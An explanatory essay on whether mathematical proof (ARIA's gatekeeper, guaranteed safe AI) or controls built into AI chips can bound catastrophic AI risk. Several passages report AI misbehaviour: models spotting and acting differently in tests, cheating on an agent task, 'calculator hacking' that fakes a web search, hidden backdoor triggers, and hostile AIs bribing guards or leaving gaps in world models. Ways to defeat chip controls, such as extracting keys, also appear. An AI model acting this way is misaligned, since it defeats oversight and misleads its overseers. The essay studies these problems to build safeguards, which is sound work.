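# Whether software verification or hardware controls can bound catastrophic AI risk

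## What it means to bound a risk, and how far testing can go

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause harm on the scale of a society or larger, such as mass death. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can show beforehand that this chance is below a stated number. Some think mathematical proof, limits built into the chips that AI runs on, or both together can show this. Others think nobody can establish such a number for advanced AI, and that safety has to rest on evidence and layers of safeguards.

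A limit on risk could be enforced in the software that decides what an AI may do, or in the hardware. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only after a proof that the chance of serious harm stays under a set limit. The plan is one of a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. Hardware controls would be built into AI chips, such as those Nvidia sells to data centres, which are processors specialised for training and running large AI models. Engineers could add features, known as hardware-enabled mechanisms, that report on a chip's use or enforce a rule about it. For instance, a chip might stop working when its licence expires.

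### Bounds and estimates

A bound is a number that the probability of an event has been shown not to exceed, given stated assumptions. An estimate is only a best guess. Suppose someone counts the marbles in a bag and finds that two out of a thousand are red. If the count is right and the draw is fair, the chance of drawing a red marble is at most 0.2%. Someone else glances into the bag and guesses 0.1%. That guess is lower, and may even be more accurate, but it doesn't show that the chance can't be higher.

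The same distinction applies to proposed guarantees for AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept several kinds. The strongest is a proof that, within a mathematical model of the world, a system meets its requirements for every input. A weaker kind is a sound upper limit on the probability that it breaks them. If neither is available, they would accept an estimate of that limit that approaches the correct value as computing time increases. With finite computing time, this is still an estimate in the sense used here.

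These proofs are a form of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement in every case its model covers. For example, a tester could press the pedestrian buttons at a set of traffic lights for a week and never see two crossing roads get a green light together. An untried sequence of presses might still cause it, and a proof can cover every possible sequence. But the proof applies only to the controller as the engineers described it. If an electrician wires a green lamp to the wrong terminal, crossing roads could still get a green light together even though the proof is valid.

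Existential risk is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Humanity could recover from a pandemic that killed a hundred million people, but not from extinction or permanent disempowerment by machines. Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors list both among the dangers that prominent AI experts have raised.

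### What a run of clean tests can show

The obvious way to find out how often a system fails is to test it many times. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A larger p makes such a clean run less likely, so statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean trials put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

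People easily overrate what a clean record shows. Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without help, from which one might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of three failures per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average would still drive a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time.

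A 95% confidence level also leaves a large chance of error for a risk of mass death, because a system slightly worse than the limit passes the test nearly one time in twenty. Cutting that chance to one in a million changes the rule from 3/n to about 14/n, which raises the number of clean trials needed from three million to fourteen million.

Engineers met this problem long ago in aircraft software, where the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that an observer with no prior knowledge, after watching a program run for some period without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another period of the same length. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch for a billion hours. A shorter test is enough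 only if the observer starts with strong confidence in the program, and then the conclusion rests mostly on that confidence. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that seeing even one failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

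AI developers are better placed than that, at least for chatbots, because they can run many conversations at once. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, so testing three million is feasible.

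Testing cannot practically show that catastrophic failures are rare enough for a system in wide use. A system that holds a billion conversations a year, with a failure rate of one in a million, would fail about a thousand times a year. If each failure could be a catastrophe, keeping the yearly risk to one in a million would require a failure rate below one in 10^15 conversations. By the rule of three, showing this would take three thousand trillion trials without a failure. Williams and his co-authors similarly note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. That should help with known kinds of danger, though they concede that it would miss failures that come with new abilities and that old conversations do not trigger.

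### The assumptions behind the rule

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, that real use resembles the tests, that nobody is trying to make the system fail, and that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Each assumption is doubtful for advanced AI, and the last may be the weakest.

Tests count as separate trials only if they are independent. A thousand rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to a thousand. When an AI agent works on a task for hours, its earlier steps create the situation for each later one, so the steps are not independent trials either. A developer also cannot safely assume that backup systems fail independently. That assumption makes redundancy look like an easy way to reach very low failure rates, because two components that each fail once in a thousand times would fail together only once in a million.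 Littlewood and Strigini point out that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli add that testing cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates where the argument depends on it.

Developers can work on making tests resemble real use, which is why the simulated conversations were based on real ones. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI later measured, which is accurate enough to be useful for ordinary misbehaviour. The worst miss for one model, GPT-5.4, concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated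 and real settings, which they think can be fixed. Even so, a forecast that can be wrong by a factor of twenty because the test differs from real use provides only a weak bound on risk.

Test conditions are harder to match to deployment when tasks are longer. OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after a series of incidents, and now holds that an evaluation should reflect the kind and length of tasks the model performs in deployment. A more general difficulty is that powerful AI changes the world it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that conditions of use will drift away from test conditions.

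An adversary breaks the rule more directly, because the rule concerns inputs drawn at random and an attacker searches for the one input in a million that works. OpenAI and others spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger in a model and use cryptographic methods to make it very hard to find for anyone who does not already know it. Red-teaming, in which skilled people attack a model before its release, will find some of these weaknesses. But red-teamers cannot try everything, and in Dalrymple's view a clean result gives "very little assurance" about cases they did not cover.

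The remaining assumption is that a system behaves the same in tests as in use. Today's models can often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and within each closed-source family the newest model did best. Standard tests can be very easy to spot. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every set of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It labelled 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, so better test design removes much of the problem for ordinary chat.

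A model's ability to recognise a test is harmless unless it changes how the model behaves, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This result is tentative because it comes from one task, and the previous version of the model hardly changed its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction: all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the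 test made a large difference, and an incorrect description of the purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested.

The 3/n limit would still hold, though it would be too pessimistic, if models always behaved worse on tests, but nobody can count on that for a new model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. In the same post, cheema complains that the company gives little or no indication of how far the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.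 According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

### Five ways for the harm to happen anyway

A proof avoids the counting problem, since it covers cases that nobody has tried. It does not avoid assumptions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

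P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The second part of the formula then comes to one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Correcting a flaw will nearly always raise the estimate, because a figure as small as one in a billion leaves very little room below it. Assuming that one argument in a thousand is flawed is not harsh. The same paper cites an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones do.

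Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce mistakes in proofs about software. They were more worried that the formal description of the product and its surroundings, which a proof relies on, might not match reality. In guaranteed safe AI, this description has two main parts. The world model is a mathematical account of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, such as how far a car travels after it brakes. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. For example, it might require the chance of hitting a pedestrian to stay below some figure per mile.

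With those two terms, a simple sum is enough to track the whole dispute. If an AI causes a catastrophe in a world that uses such controls, at least one of the five things in the table must have happened. The chance of such a catastrophe is therefore at most the sum of their five separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What happens | Invented chance |
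|---|---|
| The system breaks its specification although the world model is right | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| The world model is wrong | 1 in 1,000 |
| The specification leaves out a harm | 1 in 2,000 |
| The software or hardware does not do what the proof describes | 1 in 10,000 |
| An AI outside the controls does the harm | 1 in 100 |

(If the specification tolerates some small chance of harm, that chance belongs in the first row.)

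The total is about 1.16%, or one in 86, and most of it comes from the last row. A proof a thousand times stronger would leave the total at 1.16%, while halving the last figure would lower it to 0.66%. Real numbers might be quite different, but the largest will still dominate the total, and reducing the others will barely change it.

Proof applies directly to the first row. Chip controls mostly affect the last row, by making it harder to run a dangerous AI outside the rules, but they also add their own possible failures to the fourth. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their method alone cannot address the last row, writing that technical solutions are "not sufficient if the solutions are not globally implemented". How low the total should be is a separate question about numerical targets for risk. Whatever the target, the total is only an estimate, not a bound, if any of the five figures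 is a best guess.

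## The case for requiring mathematical proof of safety

Supporters of mathematical proof worry mostly about an intelligent opponent. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) consider how people could control a hostile artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as humans at nearly everything. It could bribe or blackmail its guards and look for cases that testers had missed. But however intelligent it was, it could not prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They conclude that mathematical proof is the most powerful tool for controlling such a system.

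### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so finding a proof can take enormous effort. Checking one only requires going through its steps one at a time. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line proof checker for Metamath, a language for writing formal proofs. The checker's running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

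An untrusted AI can therefore do the hard work of writing a program and proving it safe. Suppose a hostile AI writes a control program for a chemical plant, along with a proof that the program never lets the pressure exceed a limit. The checker rejects the proof if it has a gap, and if the proof is valid, the program respects the limit in every case the proof covers, whatever the AI intended. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". They would also keep people in charge of the requirement, with AI helping them notice what they had left out, since a hostile AI could otherwise give a valid proof of something useless.

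In 1998 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, so that a computer can check the proof before running the program. The original applications were modest, such as showing that a program does not confuse one kind of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro want every powerful AI to be proof-carrying code and every powerful computer to run nothing else.

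Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect these AIs to be ordinary software. Neural networks would discover how to do a task, and AI tools would turn what they had learned into code. Either the network would write the code itself, or another AI would work out its methods by examining its internals. Tegmark and Omohundro think this need not reduce performance, because neural networks' advantage comes from how they learn, not how they run. This is the most speculative part of the plan. They admit that an AI may need to be an AGI before it can write out everything it knows as code, which some researchers would consider too late. Three years later, the leading AI models are still neural networks.

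Proofs could also guard against people who misuse AI. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under their proposal, the AI would not produce a design without a proof that it was safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would run without a proof. Any one of these checks could stop the attack, but each needs a precise definition of safety. Defining "safe for humans" for a strand of DNA is much harder than defining a pressure limit for a chemical plant.

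### The "only path" argument

In *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*, Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people need technology for which a safety proof exists. They start with Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his more famous incompleteness theorems. It implies that any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they reason that if no proof exists that it always stays safe, some sequence of events must make it unsafe. A powerful enough AGI might find that sequence, and a hostile one would use it.

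They add that somebody must produce the proof. A system could be safe without anyone having proved it, but people would then have to rely on evidence and belief, and a clever adversary can manipulate both.

The step about finite computers is sound and hardly needs Gödel, since one could in principle list and check every state. But a flaw can exist and still be too hard for anyone to find. Take a file locked with a 128-bit encryption key. Nobody can prove that the file can't be opened without being told the key, because someone might guess it. But there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. An attacker who had made a trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about a one in a billion chance of success. A sensible requirement for such a system limits the probability of a break-in rather than demanding that break-ins be impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs of such limits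 among the problems they want researchers to work on.

The argument also shows at most that proof is necessary, and leaves open whether anyone can produce one. Someone could accept every step, doubt that anyone will ever prove an AGI safe, and conclude that nobody should build one.

Tegmark and Omohundro have more direct objections to the alternatives. AI companies train their models to behave well by rewarding answers that people prefer. But a theoretical result about language models suggests that if training makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it, some prompts will still bring it out. A careful company also can't control what others do. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, someone leaked it within a week. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro want computers themselves to check for proofs, which depends on the hardware controls covered in the next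 section.

They also argue that anyone who proposes a different approach should explain how it guarantees success. That is fair if safety requires a guarantee, which people who favour layers of safeguards generally deny.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A year later both joined the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, in making a broader and more cautious version of the case. Dalrymple and colleagues say proof may be necessary, but they do not call it the only path. They want a portfolio of methods that includes testing, partly because nobody knows when dangerous abilities will arrive. They also accept an AI that is a neural network nobody understands, provided something else can check what it does.

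Their definition of guaranteed safe AI requires a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, the component that shows how far the system meets the specification. Three conditions must hold:

- The specification expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.
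- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its surroundings that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the side of including too many possibilities.

The last condition is very demanding. A system with a flawless proof does not qualify if its world model omits one relevant side effect.

The definition needs a world model because most of the requirements that matter for catastrophic risk concern outcomes in the world, which a proof about an AI's inputs and outputs alone cannot guarantee. If an AI runs an electricity grid, an engineer can verify from its inputs and outputs that it never orders a power station to produce more than 500 megawatts. Proving that customers will keep getting power also requires a model of what happens after the order leaves the computer, including how power flows through the lines and how much people use.

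The world model also makes it possible to verify a system without understanding its reasoning. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Someone who knows the rules can check that every move is legal without knowing why the program made it. They concede that in some fields it may be easier to interpret the AI than to model its surroundings, and then it would make sense to prove things about the AI's reasoning instead.

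Proponents of requiring proof compare AI safety to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Making AI safe may be harder, because an AI could search for the weakest part of its safeguards, unlike the wind and traffic that load a bridge.

Dalrymple and colleagues also see political advantages. Outsiders can read a written specification and object to it, which they cannot do with values encoded in a neural network. Costs should also fall over time, because a developer could reuse a specification and the tools for verifying it, whereas a thorough set of tests has to be repeated for every new model. Developers would then have less reason to skimp on safety.

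Rival countries might also be able to check each other's proofs without trusting each other. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, several of which were ratified partly because countries could verify what the others were doing. The comparison leaves out that inspectors who check a proof certificate (a record of a proof that a small trusted program can check) also need to know that it belongs to the AI that is actually running. Otherwise, a government could show them a valid certificate for one system and secretly run another.

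### A gatekeeper for an electricity grid

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, set out to build this kind of system through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. One of his examples was balancing an electricity grid, where supply has to match demand from moment to moment and a large enough mismatch can cause a blackout. Wind, solar power and batteries complicate the task, so a capable AI could be valuable.

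First, engineers and AI assistants write a world model of the grid, including generators, power lines, weather and demand. Human experts have to audit it, because every later step depends on its being correct. The model assigns probabilities to some uncertainties, such as how often a certain type of transformer fails. For others, such as how people will respond to a new kind of electricity tariff, nobody has a sound basis for a probability. In these cases, which theorists call Knightian uncertainty, the model contains a range of possibilities, and the proof has to work for all of them.

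The specification comes next, and might require that the chance of the controller causing a major blackout over the next 24 hours is at most one in a million. Dalrymple's draft specification counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing, so a town losing power does not count if a storm would have cut it off anyway. People affected by the grid would have a say in what is acceptable, and ARIA planned to fund social scientists to work out how.

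Developers then adapt a powerful AI model into a controller that is easier to verify. When the verifier finds a situation in which the controller would break the specification, developers add it to the training examples. Another AI searches for a proof that the finished controller meets the specification, and a small, formally verified program checks the proof.

One kind of proof that Dalrymple lists relies on a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises over time. Here it would work as a danger score. The AI proposes a formula that gives every state of the grid a score of zero or more, and every state that counts as a major blackout a score of at least 1. It then proves that, under this controller, the expected score never rises from one step to the next. If the grid starts with a score of one in a million, the chance that it ever reaches a blackout is at most one in a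 million. Any higher chance would push the expected score above its starting value, because every blackout contributes at least 1. The proof covers every future that the world model allows, without anyone simulating them, but it doesn't cover futures that the model leaves out.

Verifying the whole controller in advance may be impractical, because the number of situations can grow exponentially. In that case, a fast verifier can check decisions while the grid is running and block any it cannot show to be safe.

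Once the controller is in use, a monitor compares incoming measurements with the world model. Suppose the model assumes that demand in a city never rises by more than 5% in a minute, and one evening it rises by 8%. The proof no longer covers what happens next, even if the grid is still working. Switching off the controller of a live grid would itself be dangerous, so Dalrymple proposes that the gatekeeper hand control to a backup controller. The backup might waste fuel by keeping extra power stations running, but its guarantee must cover a wider range of conditions than the main controller's.

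Permission to operate would also expire. After 24 hours, for example, the controller would need a new proof based on the latest forecasts, or the backup would take over. Shorter periods make the proofs easier and leave less time for the world model to go wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

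Suppose the controller makes a decision every five minutes and ε is one in 100,000. Over a day, or 288 steps, the proof holds in the real world with a probability of at least 99.7%. Over a year, that falls to at least 35%. Renewing the proof every day helps if engineers use each renewal to find and correct errors in the model. Otherwise, the 365 daily risks add up to the same yearly risk. Even the daily figure allows a 0.3% chance that the guarantee fails, which is about three thousand times the one in a million in the specification.

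### Why rivals might agree to wait

A gatekeeper only helps if developers use it, and a company that waits for proofs may lose to one that doesn't. Dalrymple therefore hoped to persuade scientists around the world that people could develop advanced AI entirely behind gatekeepers until it was safe to release superhuman AI more freely. His plan included using these safeguarded systems to defend humanity against any rogue AI. He estimated that rivals would accept the delay only if it lasted less than 15 years and safeguarded AI provided more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

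These thresholds come from a simple game with two players, who could be countries or companies. Each chooses either the safe path or the mainstream one. Winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1 if all goes well, and an accident is worth 0 to both players. On the safe path, a player earns only a fraction a of the normal returns for T years and then the full amount. Dalrymple discounts future returns by 5.33% a year, an American interest rate at the time. The share of the total value that the safe path preserves is then

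s = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − 1.0533^(−T)).

Suppose a player expects its rival to take the safe path. If the player does the same, it gets roughly s, ignoring the smaller risk of accidents on that path. If it takes the mainstream path instead, it will almost certainly win the race, but Dalrymple puts the chance of an accident on that path at 50%, because this is the least confident assumption. Winning is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and cooperation is the better choice if s is more than about 0.5. With a delay of 15 years and 5% of the value, s is 0.49, so the published thresholds are right around the break-even point.

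Dalrymple used three cases to show what the programme was supposed to change. The last column follows from the formula.

| Case | Years of delay (T) | Value in the meantime (a) | Share of total value kept (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people saw the safe path in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| How they would see it after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| How good it would really be by then | 10 | 16.9% | 66% |

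With a delay of 30 years, neither player wants a deal, even one that both would keep. With a delay of roughly 14 to 25 years, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from a deal but each would gain more by breaking it. Below about 14 years, it becomes a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. A successful demonstration would have made an agreement stable but would not have created one, because a player who expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

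The result depends heavily on the 50% chance of an accident. Even in the most favourable row of the table, a player who puts the chance at 10% expects a payoff of 0.9 from racing against a cautious rival and only about 0.66 from cooperating. Players prefer to cooperate only if they think the chance is above about a third. Dalrymple's own analysis shows that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again when accidents are unlikely. This is a serious weakness, because the developers most willing to race are probably those who worry least about accidents, and showing them that gatekeepers work would not change their minds about the danger.

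### ARIA changes course

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed. It paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, then cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop, and that he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant anyway. He wanted to spend the effort on better modelling and proof tools for those models to use. ARIA said its "conviction in the vision" had not changed.

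The strategy changed further in May 2026, when Nora Ammann, the new director, published a second version of the programme's thesis. It confirmed that the £18 million had moved to tools. Because timely international agreement on gatekeepers now seemed less likely, the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA now wants AI agents to produce software with proofs of its key security properties. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

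ARIA changed course for reasons other than a failure of gatekeepers. It never completed the demonstration that would have tested them, so the original technical claim has the same experimental support it had in 2024. Faster progress in AI helps part of that claim by making proofs easier to find. But Ammann points out that as proofs get easier to produce, more of the trust rests on the specification and the assumptions behind it. Her thesis also lists as an open question how much AI can help if it is not reliably aligned with what people want. Tegmark and Omohundro's checker protects against an AI assistant that submits a false proof, but not against one that leaves something out of the world model without disclosing it.

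The strategic argument has weakened much more. A gatekeeper does not stop an AI operating outside the controls, and such an AI was the largest of the five risks in the previous section's hypothetical sum. The planned agreement was meant to reduce that risk by getting everyone to use gatekeepers. Without an agreement, better cyber defences can make a rogue AI less harmful. They are worth building, but nobody has proved how much they lower the total, so they do not bound catastrophic risk.

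The change keeps some of the original plan. Tegmark and Omohundro listed provable cybersecurity among the easier problems to start with, and Dalrymple and colleagues expected quick partial successes there even if their more ambitious proposals failed. Certified controllers with monitors and backups, like the one in the grid example, remain on ARIA's list of possible later applications.

Dalrymple himself has moved further from the original case. In January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. If extinction is the only accident that counts, a player in his 2024 game with that estimate would do better to race. ARIA (2026) reported that he handed the programme to Ammann that spring, after almost three years in charge. The notes to a podcast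 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, quote him calling himself "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys" and describe his move to an approach that relies on AI systems having good values. His change of mind is not evidence about whether proofs work, but it counts a little against the claim that nothing else could be enough, since he had as much reason as anyone to believe it.

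Work on the mathematics continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active teams at Oxford, working on formal certification of AI agents, and at Birmingham, working on supermartingale certificates. Several other theory projects have closed.

ARIA's first call for cybersecurity proposals, issued in May 2026, has closed, but ARIA has not yet named the winners. It has since opened another call, with quarterly reviews. Teams will work in eight-week sprints, and each must state which attacks its proof covers. A separate red team will then try to break the finished software. Earlier work gives some reason for optimism. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. If ARIA's red team gets in, the most useful thing to learn will be whether it found a mistake in the verified software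 or used a kind of attack the proof did not cover.

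## The case for controls built into AI chips

A gatekeeper offers no protection against an AI that somebody runs without one. Supporters of hardware controls want to close that gap by building controls into AI chips, because nobody can train a leading AI model without a huge number of them. The idea is closely tied to the gatekeeper through Dalrymple, who came up with the most ambitious design for such chips, and ARIA, which commissioned the reports that develop it.

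### Why start with chips

Chips are much easier to count and track than software because they are physical objects that can't be copied like files. Anyone who gets hold of a model's files can copy them for almost nothing, as people did when Meta's model leaked. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calls AI chips a natural place to enforce rules because few suppliers can make them and the most advanced models need so many. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), no country can make leading chips entirely by itself. The paper adds that a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of these chips in a limited number of large data centres, so a census could find most of them.

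A rule about chips also doesn't require anyone to understand the AI. A gatekeeper for an electricity grid needs a world model of the whole grid, while enforcing a cap on training requires only an accurate count of the calculations. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple compare such a count to a car's odometer, which lets a buyer check how far a used car has been driven without trusting the seller, understanding the engine, or knowing where the car went.

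Some companies already enforce rules through their hardware. Longview Philanthropy, which funds research on these mechanisms, points out that Apple designs iPhones to block apps from outside its App Store, and that Nvidia made some of its graphics chips worse at mining cryptocurrency to keep them available for gamers.

### Reporting, limiting and stopping

The simplest mechanisms only report information, such as where a chip is. To check a chip's location, a server at a known location sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal must travel there and back, a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. This limit holds even if the owner delays the reply, since a delay can only make the chip seem farther away, but it fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key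 and replies from another place. Longview wants a prototype accurate to roughly 100 to 500 kilometres, which would usually be enough to show that a chip has left the country.

A chip can also report how much computing it has done, or confirm a claim about a particular job, such as that a model passed a safety test. A cryptographic signature ties the claim to the chip and to the exact model. Signed records could also show inspectors that a proof certificate belongs to the AI a government is actually running. The owner need not reveal much. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the model. Researchers have already built a prototype of such a test with existing security features.

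Other mechanisms limit what a chip can do. A cap on training halts any job that has used more than an agreed number of calculations. A restriction on links lets a chip exchange data only with approved partners, so an owner can't combine many small clusters into a large one. A limit on outgoing data protects against theft. A large model's files take up hundreds of gigabytes, and copying 500 gigabytes out of a data centre at one megabyte per second takes almost six days. Limits could apply to running AI as well as to training it. In a talk called *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) suggested issuing 50,000 tradable permits worldwide, like taxi medallions, and requiring one for each advanced AI agent.

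Stopping a chip remotely is hard because its owner controls what reaches it and can block a "stop" message. The solution is to make the chip stop unless it regularly receives a new signed licence. An authority can then shut the chip down by not issuing the next licence. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable kind of remote off switch. The authority can deliver licences by any channel, including one that physically lets data in but not out, so the chip never needs an ordinary internet connection.

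The length of the licence determines how quickly the switch works. With a 90-day licence, a chip could keep running for up to 90 days after the authority decides to stop it. Dalrymple would like the rules to be changeable about every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. Shorter licences burden the chip's owner more and give the issuer a great deal of power. To reduce these problems, a chip whose licence has expired could fall back to a basic mode that allows small jobs, or run on a licence from any one of several governments.

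### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Each of these mechanisms could be a separate product. The more ambitious plan, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), is to add one programmable security system to every AI chip and decide on the rules later. Its designers think that it is too early to know which rules the world will need, and that replacing millions of chips whenever the rules change would be unworkable.

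The system has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the AI chip. In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can count, encrypt or block it. The secure enclosure is a sealed case around both chips, with sensors that detect anyone trying to break in. For reporting, it may be enough that the case shows signs of damage at the next inspection. For a guarantee about the future, the enclosure has to destroy the secret keys and disable the AI chip before an intruder reaches them, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could otherwise bypass the guarantee processor.

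The design would be public, so anyone could look for hidden weaknesses. Governments that still distrusted each other could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also describe how to change the rules by agreement. Each device would hold the public keys of, for example, seven governments, and install new rules only if at least five had signed them. Important changes could require more signatures than minor ones. An update could also change who approves later updates.

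Dalrymple wants to divide control of a device between its owner and an authority. The owner should be able to trust that the device will never leak or alter data, whatever updates it receives, while the authority should be able to trust that the owner can't run forbidden computations, even with covert help from a foreign government. He originally hoped that such chips could enforce the rules by themselves, without anyone needing to know who owned them or where they were.

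In the 2025 reports, Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, retreat from that goal and say early versions probably can't achieve it. A chip can't observe malicious intent, and it would be unreasonable to trust a new device to be flawless before people have used it widely. They also doubt that early devices could rule out abusive updates in advance, since someone would first have to define "backdoor" precisely enough for a computer. They therefore expect some inspections and a register of owners, and present reporting alone as a serious alternative to enforcement.

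Engineers could build these controls in four ways, and the quickest are the least secure. Software on the computers that manage the AI chips can produce signed records of what ran, but can't prevent the owner from running something else. Firmware, the low-level code inside a chip, is harder to replace and could enforce licences on existing chips, but only with the manufacturer's help. Engineers could also retrofit a part, and Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which carries traffic between servers. Data-centre operators can already swap one maker's card for another's. The most secure option is to design the controls into the AI chip itself, but that takes longest.

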